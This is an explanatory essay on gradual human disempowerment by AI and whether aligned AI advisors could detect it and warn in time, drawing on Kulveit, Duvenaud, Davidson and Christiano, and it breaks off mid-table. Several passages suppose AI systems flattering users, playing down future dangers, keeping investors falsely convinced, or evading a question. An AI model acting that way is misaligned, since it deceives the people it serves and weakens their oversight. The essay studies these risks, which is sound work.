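# Whether AI advisors could recognize gradual human disempowerment in time to warn

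## Gradual disempowerment and the idea of an AI advisor

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, cumulative loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over work and judgment that people used to supply. It can happen without a sudden takeover. The name comes from *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which six researchers circulated in January 2025 and published that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in the paper that gradual improvements in AI could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the systems society depends on, even if no AI system plots to cause it.

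Older accounts of the danger from AI mostly describe a machine, or a group of people with machines, seizing power. The essay *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes whether anyone is seeking power from how fast power moves. A government can deliberately dismantle the checks on itself over many years, and very persuasive AI systems could quickly wreck public reasoning without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that is both unplanned and slow.

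### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people, as far as they do, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose by voting and choosing what to buy, which the paper calls explicit control. Institutions also depend on people, since factories need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with what people will tolerate, even if their leaders don't care about them. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that need. Votes and purchases then have to keep institutions in line alone, and both grow weaker once people have less to offer.

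In the economy, competition drives gradual disempowerment. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hammer company whose owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. A rival buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster, at a fraction of the cost. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must automate too or close. Customers still have control in the sense that they choose which hammer to buy, but the company no longer needs the town's workers, who have lost the wages that let them make such choices.

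Economists commonly object to stories like this one that people should always find employment at some wage. They argue that there is no fixed stock of work and that, by the principle of comparative advantage, the stronger party gains from trading even with a partner who is worse at everything, because its time has better uses. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but replies that human workers make mistakes, need supervision, and slow down a process built for machines. Hardly anyone would give a twelve-year-old an important job for a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, and he expects adults to be in much the same position next to capable machines. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that machines may eventually do a person's job for less than the person's food costs. Both replies assume machines that outdo people at nearly every task, including physical ones, and such machines do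 not yet exist.

Kulveit told CBS News that citizens matter to states because they pay taxes and fight. He compared a state run largely by AI with today's oil states, which tend toward authoritarian rule because they can finance themselves without most of their citizens. Duvenaud similarly argues that Western states granted freedom, property and self-determination over the last two or three centuries because doing so was the most effective way to grow. Automated armies and police would also make it easier to seize power, since a usurper today has to persuade soldiers to go along, whereas robots obey whoever holds the access rights. Citizens without work, living on payments from the state, would have every reason to lobby full-time for larger payments, and Duvenaud thinks that governments which found a way to shut them out would be more stable. Elections might continue throughout. The oil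 comparison is only suggestive, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It may apply more to countries whose institutions were already weak.

Culture is the hardest of the three to picture. People have always carried it, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's extreme case is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he tells it, rejected both violence and sex. Wealth and a single global culture have already weakened this check. AI systems could weaken it further by writing much of what people read and watch, passing ideas to one another without a human reader, and becoming the partner in a large share of everyday conversation. Short online videos are a small present-day example. Viewers regret the hours they spend on them, and the makers know this, but a maker who switches to long educational videos loses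 the audience. Even if every viewer and maker had a loyal AI assistant, the incentive to make the bad videos would remain.

Losses of human influence in one area make losses in another more likely. Money buys influence over laws and what people hear, and changed beliefs alter what voters and customers will accept. Someone who lives on state payments instead of wages depends on the government's goodwill just when the government needs them less.

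### Growing richer with less say

Disempowerment is relative when people remain well off but have less and less control, and absolute when they can no longer secure even basic needs. The relative kind can be mistaken for good fortune. Let *Y* be the size of the economy and *s* the share of it that people direct, so that people direct *H* = *s* × *Y*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Y* grows from 100 to 2,000 while *s* falls from 90 percent to 9 percent. *H* then doubles from 90 to 180, even though people's share has fallen to a tenth of what it was. Household income statistics would show only the doubling. *H* keeps rising as long as the economy grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks.

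Duvenaud expects something like this at first. Goods and services would become better and much cheaper, and people might live comfortably for a long time without feeling pressure to give up anything more. In his account, the trouble starts when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or electricity, runs short. People then have to bid for it against far richer rivals, and a doubled income may buy less than before. An acre that houses one family in comfort could power computers running a great many artificial minds, and other participants in the economy might come to see the family as a waste of sunlight.

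Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs personally, yet most of the new wealth went to others. As he understands the history, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms in a country that had become far richer. This supports the claim about relative decline much better than the claim about absolute ruin, because the aristocrats did not starve. Duvenaud calls the later part of his disempowerment scenario one of the fuzzier parts, and claims only that people would be in a very vulnerable position.

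Some critics accept much of this argument but doubt that it applies to all of humanity. Tom Davidson has studied how AI could help a small group seize power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he labels very rough, he argues that once wages disappear, income flows to the people who own capital, and he expects power to concentrate among them. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, particularly if truthful AI assistants could warn them. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses influence even though engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* likewise describes a future in which almost everyone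 loses any meaningful say. To people outside the small group that kept power, that future and one in which everyone loses influence would look much the same for a long time.

### A ministry over ten years

In an invented example, the transport ministry of a mid-sized democracy buys an AI system to draft memos. In the first year, officials decide what each memo is about, read the files themselves and rewrite much of the draft. By year four, the system reads all the submissions on a question, lists the options and ranks them. Officials pick from the list and reject the top option in about one case in five. By year ten, they reject it in about one case in a hundred, and few of them have read the files behind the decisions they approve. No minister ever ordered that decisions be handed over to the system, and the staff who used to write such files from scratch have retired or moved on.

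Drafting like that in year one is already common. Japan began a pilot in May 2026 that covers about 180,000 government employees, according to The Straits Times' *Japan govt launches large-scale Gen AI pilot programme for civil servants*. By the end of the year, its developers hope to test a function that drafts answers to questions from members of parliament, a task that takes officials more than seven hours on average. Officials would still be responsible for checking the facts and making the policy judgments. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reports that public servants in Ireland use AI mainly to draft, summarize and process documents, and that a paper urges ministers to redesign whole services around it.

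ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation wanted to go further and write regulations with Google's Gemini. An official told staff that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and that going from an idea to a draft ready for White House review should take 30 days. Undark (2026), which reprinted the report, also includes a prediction by Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity chief in the same department, that people will eventually only supervise "AI-to-AI interactions." One official's forecast is weak support for year ten of the example, but it shows that someone inside such a department can imagine it.

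A ministry that relies more and more on AI may have no record of how much it does so. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the British Ministry of Defence, in answer to a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central count of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces.

### Advisors, principals and alignment

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is meant to hold even if the ministry's system is neither defective nor treacherous. It applies to AI that is intent-aligned, which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "trying to do what you want it to do." This definition covers the system's aims, but not how much it knows, how well it reasons, or whether the person it serves wants anything sensible. An intent-aligned system can therefore overlook a slow change even while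 trying to do what its user wants.

The "you" in Christiano's phrase is the principal, the person or body that the system serves, and the example has several candidates. If the principal is the ministry, the system tries to do what the ministry wants, which in most weeks is to clear the files. It could do this faithfully for ten years while citizens lose their influence over the roads they use and the fares they pay. If the principal is the minister, the system may pay close attention to her control over the department and little to parliament's control over her. Citizens could have their own AI systems, but Duvenaud doubts that governments would permit ones loyal enough to help organize effective opposition. He thinks a government might keep fully obedient systems for itself and leave everyone else with restricted versions.

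An AI advisor is a system that people ask for forecasts, assessments or recommendations, while a person or body makes the decision. The ministry's system formally remains an advisor throughout, because an official signs every file in year ten as in year one. But the official still decides only if he could have chosen differently, which requires time to read the file, enough knowledge to find fault with it, and a worked-out alternative.

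Approving a great deal of AI advice does not by itself show that people have been disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, counts deference as disempowering only if it leads people to see reality wrongly, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to whole societies. People delegate decisions all the time, and the danger begins when they permanently lose the practical means to change the objectives, challenge the results and revise the arrangement. Suppose that in year ten the transport ministry could still assemble a team to rework a bridge program by hand, or run for a month with the system switched off. It would then have kept its authority despite delegating a great deal. If nobody is left who can judge a bridge program without the system, the ministry's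 approval is only a formality.

Both ministries could have the same approval rate, with one in a hundred rejected. A minister who wanted to know which of the two she was running might ask an AI advisor, either the system that ranks her files or one from outside. A government or an electorate could ask the same about itself. Could an honest, capable and intent-aligned AI advisor recognize this loss of influence while it is happening, and warn of it specifically enough and early enough that people could still reverse it?

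## The claim that aligned advisors would warn, and what "in time" means

Several researchers who worry about other risks from AI, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, expect honest advisors to foresee gradual disempowerment. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Greenblatt agreed that giving people AI systems that faithfully represent them would address the problem fairly directly. He added that Kulveit and his co-authors disagreed, and one of them confirmed this.

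### Why people might expect a warning

The optimistic argument is that people will in any case train AI systems to give advice, and will ask them where each possible arrangement leads before rebuilding a ministry or a company around AI. If the systems predict that an arrangement will end with no person in control, people will choose a different one.

The argument doesn't require people to keep making the decisions themselves. A company might let AI systems set its prices and run its factories, because a board that deliberates for a week would lose to a rival that decides in seconds. The directors could still ask an AI advisor whether they are about to lose control of the company. Self-interest is reason enough to ask, since shareholders want the profits and ministers want their orders followed. The argument makes an exception for problems that no one can solve alone.

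Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual loss of power leaves years in which to study it, with powerful AI to help, and that people have more reason to stop it as it becomes more extreme. In an AI takeover or a coup, he writes, the danger may become apparent only when it is too late, and whoever is seizing power will fight any response. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

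Another version of the argument relies on how visible the results would be. It assumes that AI systems do not lie outrageously, that people still own them, and that no world war is under way. Owners and politicians could then see what an automated state produces, even if they had no idea how it works. If people were going hungry while machines built monuments, some politician would campaign against the monuments and win. Optimists add that if an AI system as capable as a person could not notice the problem, people could not notice it either, so there would be little point in working on it today.

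The argument depends on four premises:

1. There is a fact to recognize. At a given time, it is either true or false that some group of people is losing influence in a way that will be hard to reverse.
2. A capable advisor can recognize this from the evidence it has.
3. It can do so early enough for people to respond.
4. It can explain the danger in words that the principal can check.

The argument also depends on people having such an advisor, asking it the question and acting on the answer. Much of the criticism is about these conditions, and it could be right even if the advisors never missed anything.

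### Whose influence?

Optimists say that "we" will ask the AI systems, but it matters who "we" are. Davidson pictured a few dozen people in control. Kulveit answered, in a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that the person nominally in charge of a large institution is often closer to its servant. His example was HMRC, the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name and descends from bodies that collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but the present king has almost no say.

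Someone else in the same discussion objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, James II tried again and was deposed, and later kings gave up much of their remaining power after seeing the revolutions in America and France. An advisor at court would almost certainly have noticed these events.

The objection works well for the seventeenth century and less well afterwards. In 1708 Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill on the Scottish militia, and no British monarch has refused assent to a bill since. At the time this was an ordinary use of a royal power, and it became the last one because her successors never used the power again. In 1708 there was no loss of power for an advisor to recognize, but by 1780 an advisor could have pointed out that the power had gone unused for seventy years.

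Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI systems would be aligned with. If they served the American government as a whole, he argued, nobody in particular would direct them and officials would approve whatever they produced. If they served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and other parts of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officeholders would not see the first outcome coming and change the systems' goals.

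The answer to Davidson depends on which people he means. A president could gain power over her department in the same year that the legislature loses power over both the president and the department. "Is humanity losing influence?" is therefore a poor question to put to an advisor, because the answer may differ for every group and every kind of decision. It is much better to ask, "Could parliament still cancel this road program against the system's recommendation, and produce an alternative within a year?" That question specifies a body, a decision and a period, and it has a true answer. The first premise holds for questions of that kind, but it is doubtful for the broad question that people are most likely to ask.

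### Loyal, wise and good at forecasting

Some critics hold that an advisor cannot be both aligned with one person and wise, because a person's wishes conflict. For example, an official may want to keep her authority, avoid hearing that the system she championed is eroding it, and have the files cleared by Friday. An advisor can influence which of these wishes prevails by emphasizing some consequences over others. If it simply serves her current wishes, it offers no foresight unless she asks for it. If its developers train it to favor what she would want after reflection, the foresight comes from the developers, and the system is steering her to some extent. She may be better off, but she has less of the control that alignment was meant to protect.

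This shows a real tension, but some go too far in calling the combination "incoherent." A good family doctor is loyal to a patient and still tells him things he would rather not hear. A patient who asks a direct question has also made clear that he wants the answer more than he wants to avoid bad news. The difficulty is greatest for warnings that nobody requested, but even then it concerns what an advisor tells its principal, and the advisor may still have recognized the danger.

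Uneven ability threatens the second premise more directly. AI companies build the abilities that customers pay for and that training can produce. Their systems could outdo every human expert at programming, law and chemistry and still be poor judges of where a society is heading, partly because forecasts that take decades to check give developers almost nothing to train on. Near the end of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson makes the best case he can for the view he doubts. He writes there that even superintelligent AIs might be unclear about where things lead, but he gives the possibility only one sentence and no probability.

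It would undercut his own reply, since a truthful assistant that cannot see the danger will report none. Elsewhere in the essay, Davidson does offer a reason to expect rapid improvement. Millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could work on alignment for years while the drift continued. That should help a great deal where an experiment takes an afternoon, but less with finding out what happens to a ministry after its experienced staff retire, because the retirements still take years.

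The optimists' fallback is weak for a similar reason. Even if neither an advisor nor its principals could foresee the loss today, people could still do useful work now, such as testing how well officials can judge a bridge program unaided. An advisor in 2036 will need those 2026 results to tell whether officials have lost that ability, and if nobody has run the tests, no amount of intelligence will recover the answer.

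### Waiting for something obviously bad

The argument from visibility is strongest for the worst outcomes, because hungry people notice that they are hungry. In relative disempowerment, however, nothing may look obviously bad until late in the process. The leaders in Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* stop directing most of the world's resources toward anything people value, but they do not expect to die, so they have only a weak selfish reason to object. Davidson finds it harder to believe that people would fail to see their own deaths coming, or would not try hard to coordinate in response.

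Obvious harm is therefore a lagging indicator, because it appears only after the change it is supposed to reveal. If AI comes to shape culture, it may change what people count as bad. People may also like what they get in return for relying on AI. Some junior programmers already accept code from AI tools that they could not have written, because it lets them work faster. People who are content with such a trade do not complain about it, so complaints are a poor measure of how much they have given up.

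The assumption that AI systems will not lie outrageously rules out fewer harms than it seems to. Much commercial and political manipulation uses true statements, chosen and timed for their effect. Many harms also arise from competition, without any single act that an inspector could condemn. If every firm in an industry removes its last human reviewer because its rivals have done so, each decision is legal, documented and sensible for the firm that makes it.

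None of this proves that an advisor would warn too late. An advisor can look for causes as well as complaints, and might report that the reviewers are disappearing while customers are still delighted. But the reassurance then depends on the advisor's ability to forecast, because harm becomes obvious to the public too late.

### Warnings that a principal can check

A minister who receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it. Davidson describes a scenario that counts against his own view, in which people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and their political side. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but other companies' customers deny that these are any more truthful, even when careful studies show that their own systems reason worse, and they take the warnings as attacks. AI systems become reliable about matters that anyone can verify but play down future dangers.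 Developers eventually stop offering truthful systems on some topics, and their own employees may lose access to them too.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though he still judged it a minor threat. He argued that companies have to make AI truthful wherever customers can check it, and that this truthfulness might well carry over to other subjects. Staff would also have strong reasons to want truthful systems for internal use. Whether truthfulness does carry over to subjects nobody can check is an empirical question. Forecasts of slow social change are the hard case, because nobody can check them for years.

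An advisor can reduce the problem by breaking a forecast into claims about the present. A minister who hears that her ministry is losing its independence has to take the warning on trust. But she can test the claim that only four people in the bridge division can find an error in a program without using the system, even if she suspects that the system flatters her or that its maker has an interest in alarming her. Whether having so few competent people will lead to a loss of control is still open to argument.

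A minister could also consult several advisors. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes legally requiring AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models, so that those companies can adapt them to the interests of different users. This would be less of a security risk than publishing the models. The minister could then buy a second opinion from a company with no stake in the ministry's main system. That would help against flattery and bias. It would help less against a blind spot, because advisors adapted from the same underlying model may all share it, and their agreement would then count for little more than one opinion.

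### Replies that concern acting

The author who confirmed Greenblatt's account in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gave a reason unrelated to foresight. Even fully aligned personal AI representatives, the author wrote, won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in people's favor. In such problems, everybody would gain if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do.

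Suppose two rival companies each ask their AI systems for a plan to win the coming year. One company's owners want the most powerful plan available. The other's add the condition that they must remain in charge. If that condition weakens the plan at all, and if only the stronger company survives, the company without human control wins. This would happen even if advisors on both sides predicted it exactly and the owners believed them.

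Optimists argue that the second company's AI system can compete just as hard as its rival's while letting people decide what the winnings are for, and that this condition may put the company at almost no disadvantage once alignment works. Davidson adds that the leading states and AI companies are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation easier. Pessimists respond that governments have done less than climate scientists say is needed, despite decades of detailed warnings. They add that people who run AI companies speak openly of catastrophic risks but continue because they expect a competitor to continue if they stop.

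An advisor might also see the danger and decline to help. If its overseers have trained it never to help undermine the state, it might confirm that the government is slipping out of human control but change the subject when asked what to do about it.

In all these cases a correct warning arrives, so they leave open whether an advisor could recognize the loss. They matter here only because conflict, bargaining and distrust lengthen the time between a warning and an effective response.

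### General and specific warnings

Military intelligence services have long struggled with what counts as a warning. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy Department sent its commander at Pearl Harbor, Admiral Husband Kimmel, a message labeled a war warning. The department expected an aggressive Japanese move within days and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. The army commander in Hawaii, General Walter Short, received a similar message from his superiors. He prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard. Japanese bombers attacked them there ten days later.

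Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) became the standard study of this failure. She argued that American officials had many signals of the coming attack, but these were mixed with far more irrelevant and contradictory reports, which she called noise. Officials could tell which reports had mattered only after the attack. Richard Betts, a political scientist, went further in a 1978 article that called intelligence failures inevitable. He argued that evidence is ambiguous, that leaders interpret it through what they already believe, and that remedies create new problems. For instance, analysts who sound the alarm more often miss fewer attacks but teach their superiors to ignore alarms.

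Cynthia Grabo, a US government warning analyst for decades, wrote a handbook for her colleagues that later appeared as *Anticipating Surprise*. She recommended listing in advance the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, so that analysts would know what to watch for. She also insisted that a warning does not exist until the person who must act has received it and knows he has been warned.

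These writers help to separate two kinds of warning that an AI advisor might give. A general warning states that a kind of danger exists, without giving a date, a size or a decision to make. A specific warning states that a named trend will pass a named point by about a certain time unless something is done. In the transport ministry, a general warning would be that heavy use of AI may weaken officials' judgment. A specific warning would be that, at the present rate of retirement, fewer than five people will be able to check a bridge program by the end of year six, and that training a replacement takes three years. By Grabo's standard, the specific warning is better, because a minister who hears it knows which decision she has to make.

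The comparison with intelligence work has limits. An army preparing to attack has a plan, and analysts know from earlier wars how armies prepare. Gradual disempowerment has no enemy or planned date, and no society has gone through it with AI, so there is no record from which to draw up a list of warning signs. One advantage is that nobody has to conceal it, so a ministry, for example, can count its own retirements.

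General warnings about a loss of human influence to AI already exist, and some include numerical estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, the specialists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

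The specialists saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from each of 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. Their average estimate for the concentration of power through AI was 18 percent. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume sensible, cost-effective precautions, that average fell to 11 percent, and all 24 risks stayed at 5 percent or higher.

One of the study's 24 risks, loss of human agency and autonomy, is close to the subject here. The study defines it as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, until people may feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape their own lives. Of the 272 specialists, 127 claimed expertise in this risk. One of them kept their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from it at 10 percent, or 5 percent with precautions, reasoning that cheap measures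 seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another expected the problem to be badly neglected over the next five years, even though those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst cases. A third, writing about overreliance on AI, said that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing."

The percentages may be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were specialists in AI risk without a tested forecasting record, and that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants rated only subjects they knew, which may be the ones they worry about most. In other long-range surveys, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records.

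The survey may also underrate slow harms because of its design. Overreliance on AI came eighth when all participants chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated severity over five years. The gap may partly reflect who answered each question. It may also arise because it is easier to imagine a cyberattack than a slow social change passing a threshold of deaths or dollars, a problem the study raises. A decline that takes fifteen years could be well under way in 2030 and still be rated minor.

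These results give a period and a scale of harm, but they are still much closer to a general warning than to a specific one. They include no trend that a government could follow and no level at which it should act, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work. A figure of 11 percent can justify spending money on the problem, but a transport minister could not use it to decide whether to hire bridge engineers this year.

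An AI advisor that has read this literature can repeat such warnings on request, but the optimistic argument depends on it doing more. A minister choosing between two arrangements already knows that AI in general carries risks. She needs to know which arrangement will leave her unable to change course, and by when.

### What "in time" requires

A warning is in time if people can complete their response before the point of no return, after which lost influence could not be recovered at any realistic cost. Let *t* be the date of the warning, *R* the time needed to respond, and *T* the point of no return. The condition is

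*t* + *R* < *T*.

The response time *R* runs from hearing the warning to having the remedy in place, and includes checking the claim, agreeing on a plan and carrying it out. The date *t* cannot fall before the end of the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a change until the advisor has enough evidence to say that it has begun.

In the ministry, suppose that the point of no return comes at the end of year ten, when the last officials who could rebuild the old way of working have left. If it always took two years to train successors, a warning any time before the end of year eight would be early enough. But the officials who could train them are retiring, so suppose instead that the response takes two years at the start and half a year longer for every year that passes, giving *R* = 2 + *t*/2. The condition becomes *t* + 2 + *t*/2 < 10, so *t* must be less than about 5.3.

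With these invented numbers, the deadline for a useful warning moves from the end of year eight to early in year six. In year four, officials were still rejecting the system's first choice in one case out of five. To be in time, an advisor would have to warn within about a year of that, when most people would have seen the ministry as a careful organization using a helpful tool.

In reality, the date of the point of no return would also be uncertain. Suppose that it is equally likely to fall at any time between the end of year eight and the end of year sixteen, and that a response always takes four years. A warning at the end of year four is certain to be in time. A warning at the end of year six has a 75 percent chance of being in time, and one at the end of year eight has a 50 percent chance. Each year of waiting after year four brings better evidence but lowers the chance by 12.5 percentage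 points. An advisor that waits until it is sure may therefore warn too late, while one that warns early will sometimes be wrong, with the effect on its credibility that Betts described.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily but cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought dust from untarred roads was the most serious problem. Dust was a real nuisance that officials knew how to tackle, but they had no good way to predict what cars would do to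 cities.

Davidson's advice to deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges assumes that we will recognize the problem before it becomes too difficult to correct. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that recognition will often come too late, but there are exceptions. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Although the gases had been in use for decades, industry replaced most of them within a few years because manufacturers could develop substitutes.

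A ministry can replace an AI system that writes its files only with people who can write them, and in the example it is losing those people. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. The ministry could follow this advice by having officials write one file in twenty without the system every year, so that experienced staff remain to train the others. If that kept the response time at two years, a warning at the end of year seven would still be in time. Without this practice, the response would take five and a half years, and the ministry would have three.

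## How human influence could be measured

An advisor that counts the officials who can check a bridge program measures one skill in one ministry. To report that people are losing influence over transport policy, or over the state as a whole, it needs a definition of influence that it can apply to evidence. Three senses of the word matter here. Formal control is the authority to approve or refuse, which in the ministry belongs to whoever signs the file. People have causal influence if the outcome would have been different had they wanted something else. Benefit depends on whose interests the outcome serves.

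### Signing, deciding and gaining

In year ten of the ministry's story, officials still sign every file, so they have as much formal control as they did in year one. Their causal influence depends on whether the system's rankings would change if their priorities did, which the signatures don't show. Suppose the officials came to care more about railways than about roads. If the system responds to what they say by ranking rail projects higher the following week, they still have a good deal of influence, even though they hardly read the files. If the ranking rests on targets that a contractor set in year two and nobody has revised, their change of mind has no effect on it.

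Benefit can differ from both. Road deaths might fall and trains might run on time under either arrangement. A patient under general anesthetic has no influence over the operation but may benefit greatly from it, while voters can decide a referendum and end up worse off.

Duvenaud argues that governments treat people well because they need them, even when people have little control over government. He told 80,000 Hours that this control is already very weak, in the West as well as in dictatorships. If he is right, health and income could have improved for two centuries without much popular control, and statistics on them would be a poor way to detect that governments were ceasing to need people. If votes and strikes contributed more to those improvements than he allows, the same statistics are a better guide to control.

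Causal influence is the sense of influence closest to what people fear losing, and it is the hardest to observe. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. There is no record of what B would otherwise have done, because it never happened. An advisor has to estimate it by experiment or by comparing similar cases, or else settle for an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for influence.

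### Shares of the economy

The most familiar indicators are the labor share of output and the consumer spending share, both from the national accounts. The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. It takes both figures as signs that people mostly produce things for other people. If AI systems took over most of the work and governments did not redistribute the income, the labor share would move toward zero and households would lose most of their power as customers. Statisticians already publish both series, which is a large practical advantage.

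But when the labor share falls, the money may go to human shareholders, who would then direct more of the economy than before. That would shift influence from workers to other people, which is closer to Davidson's fear of concentrated power than to a loss by humanity as a whole. Consumer spending, on the other hand, can hide a loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on more product recommendation, hiring and investment decisions. Consumer spending could stay at 70 percent even if AI systems chose most of what people bought, because households would still be paying.

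Much less data exists on human influence over culture and the state. A researcher could estimate what share of widely read text AI systems wrote, or how many of a year's new laws a member of parliament could explain without help. Both estimates would take a lot of work, and people would argue about the definitions. For example, it is unclear how to count an article that a journalist outlined, an AI system drafted and an editor cut by half.

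Even a perfect series of measurements would not show how close people were to disempowerment. Doctors can interpret a blood pressure reading because they have seen what happened to many patients with similar readings. No such record exists for the loss of human influence to AI. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions' reliance on people is hard to appreciate "because we have never seen its absence." If the labor share fell from 60 to 50 percent, an advisor could report the fall accurately and still not know whether it had taken people a sixth of the way to disempowerment or most of the way. Culture is even harder to assess, because the people who judge whether their culture still serves them formed their standards within it and have no external reference point.

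Mathematical notation does not remove the difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the problem as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*),

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for the consequential things that AI systems can do at time *t*, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, as the paper acknowledges, so *G* is shorthand for a comparison and nobody can compute it. A widening gap would not prove that control had become inadequate, because the safeguards might still have room to spare. An unchanged gap might already be unsafe.

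### When the indicator improves and the thing itself decays

Christiano gave an early account of how such indicators could fail in his March 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He wrote that a developer can train a machine learning system toward any goal with quick, countable results by trying many things and keeping what works. Winning a woman's vote is such a goal, but helping her work out whether the candidate would bring about the society she wants is not, because nobody can score the result for years. Christiano expected AI to make countable goals much easier to reach and to help far less with the rest.

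Societies therefore rely on proxies. They use profit to measure value to customers, and the number of complaints to measure the quality of policing. At first the proxy and the real thing improve together, since catching burglars is a good way to reduce complaints about burglary. Later it becomes easier to discourage people from complaining, or to make them feel safe when they are not. People notice the early abuses and fix the measure. In Christiano's account, the fixes eventually become too complicated for people to make by themselves, so AI systems take over that work. Those systems also pursue something countable, such as wealth on paper rather than effective control over resources. He imagined investors whose advisors keep them convinced that their money is changing the world when it is not. He did not expect there to be a single moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong.

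Economists know a simpler form of the problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The ministry could run into this without meaning to. Suppose its leaders, worried about the falling rejection rate, require officials to reject the system's first choice in at least one file in ten. Busy officials would soon find the files where the choice matters least and reject the system's first choice in those. The rate would recover, but the officials would not have learned any more about bridges.

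Targeting an indicator does more damage the easier it is to fake the indicator than to improve it honestly. Governments have tried for more than a century to reduce infant mortality, and the figure is still a good guide to infant health wherever officials register births and deaths properly, because a death is hard to hide. The ministry could also choose indicators that are hard to fake. For example, an examiner could plant errors in a bridge program and count how many the officials find without the system. Officials could fake a good score only by cheating, which an examiner can watch for. Christiano's argument is strongest for impressions and reported satisfaction and weaker for such tests, though somebody still has to design the tests and keep paying for them.

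### Counting decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, starts instead from the structure of decisions. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective decision. A coalition is decisive if, whenever its members agree, the group decides their way, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member.

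Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions (sets of members that can settle a matter), along with the size of the minimal coalitions and their mix of people and AI systems. They argue that these metrics apply to many kinds of decision processes and make it possible to compare changes across them.

A hypothetical committee of five approves road programs by simple majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

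| Seats held by AI | Minimal majorities of people only | Mixed minimal majorities | Minimal majorities of AI only |
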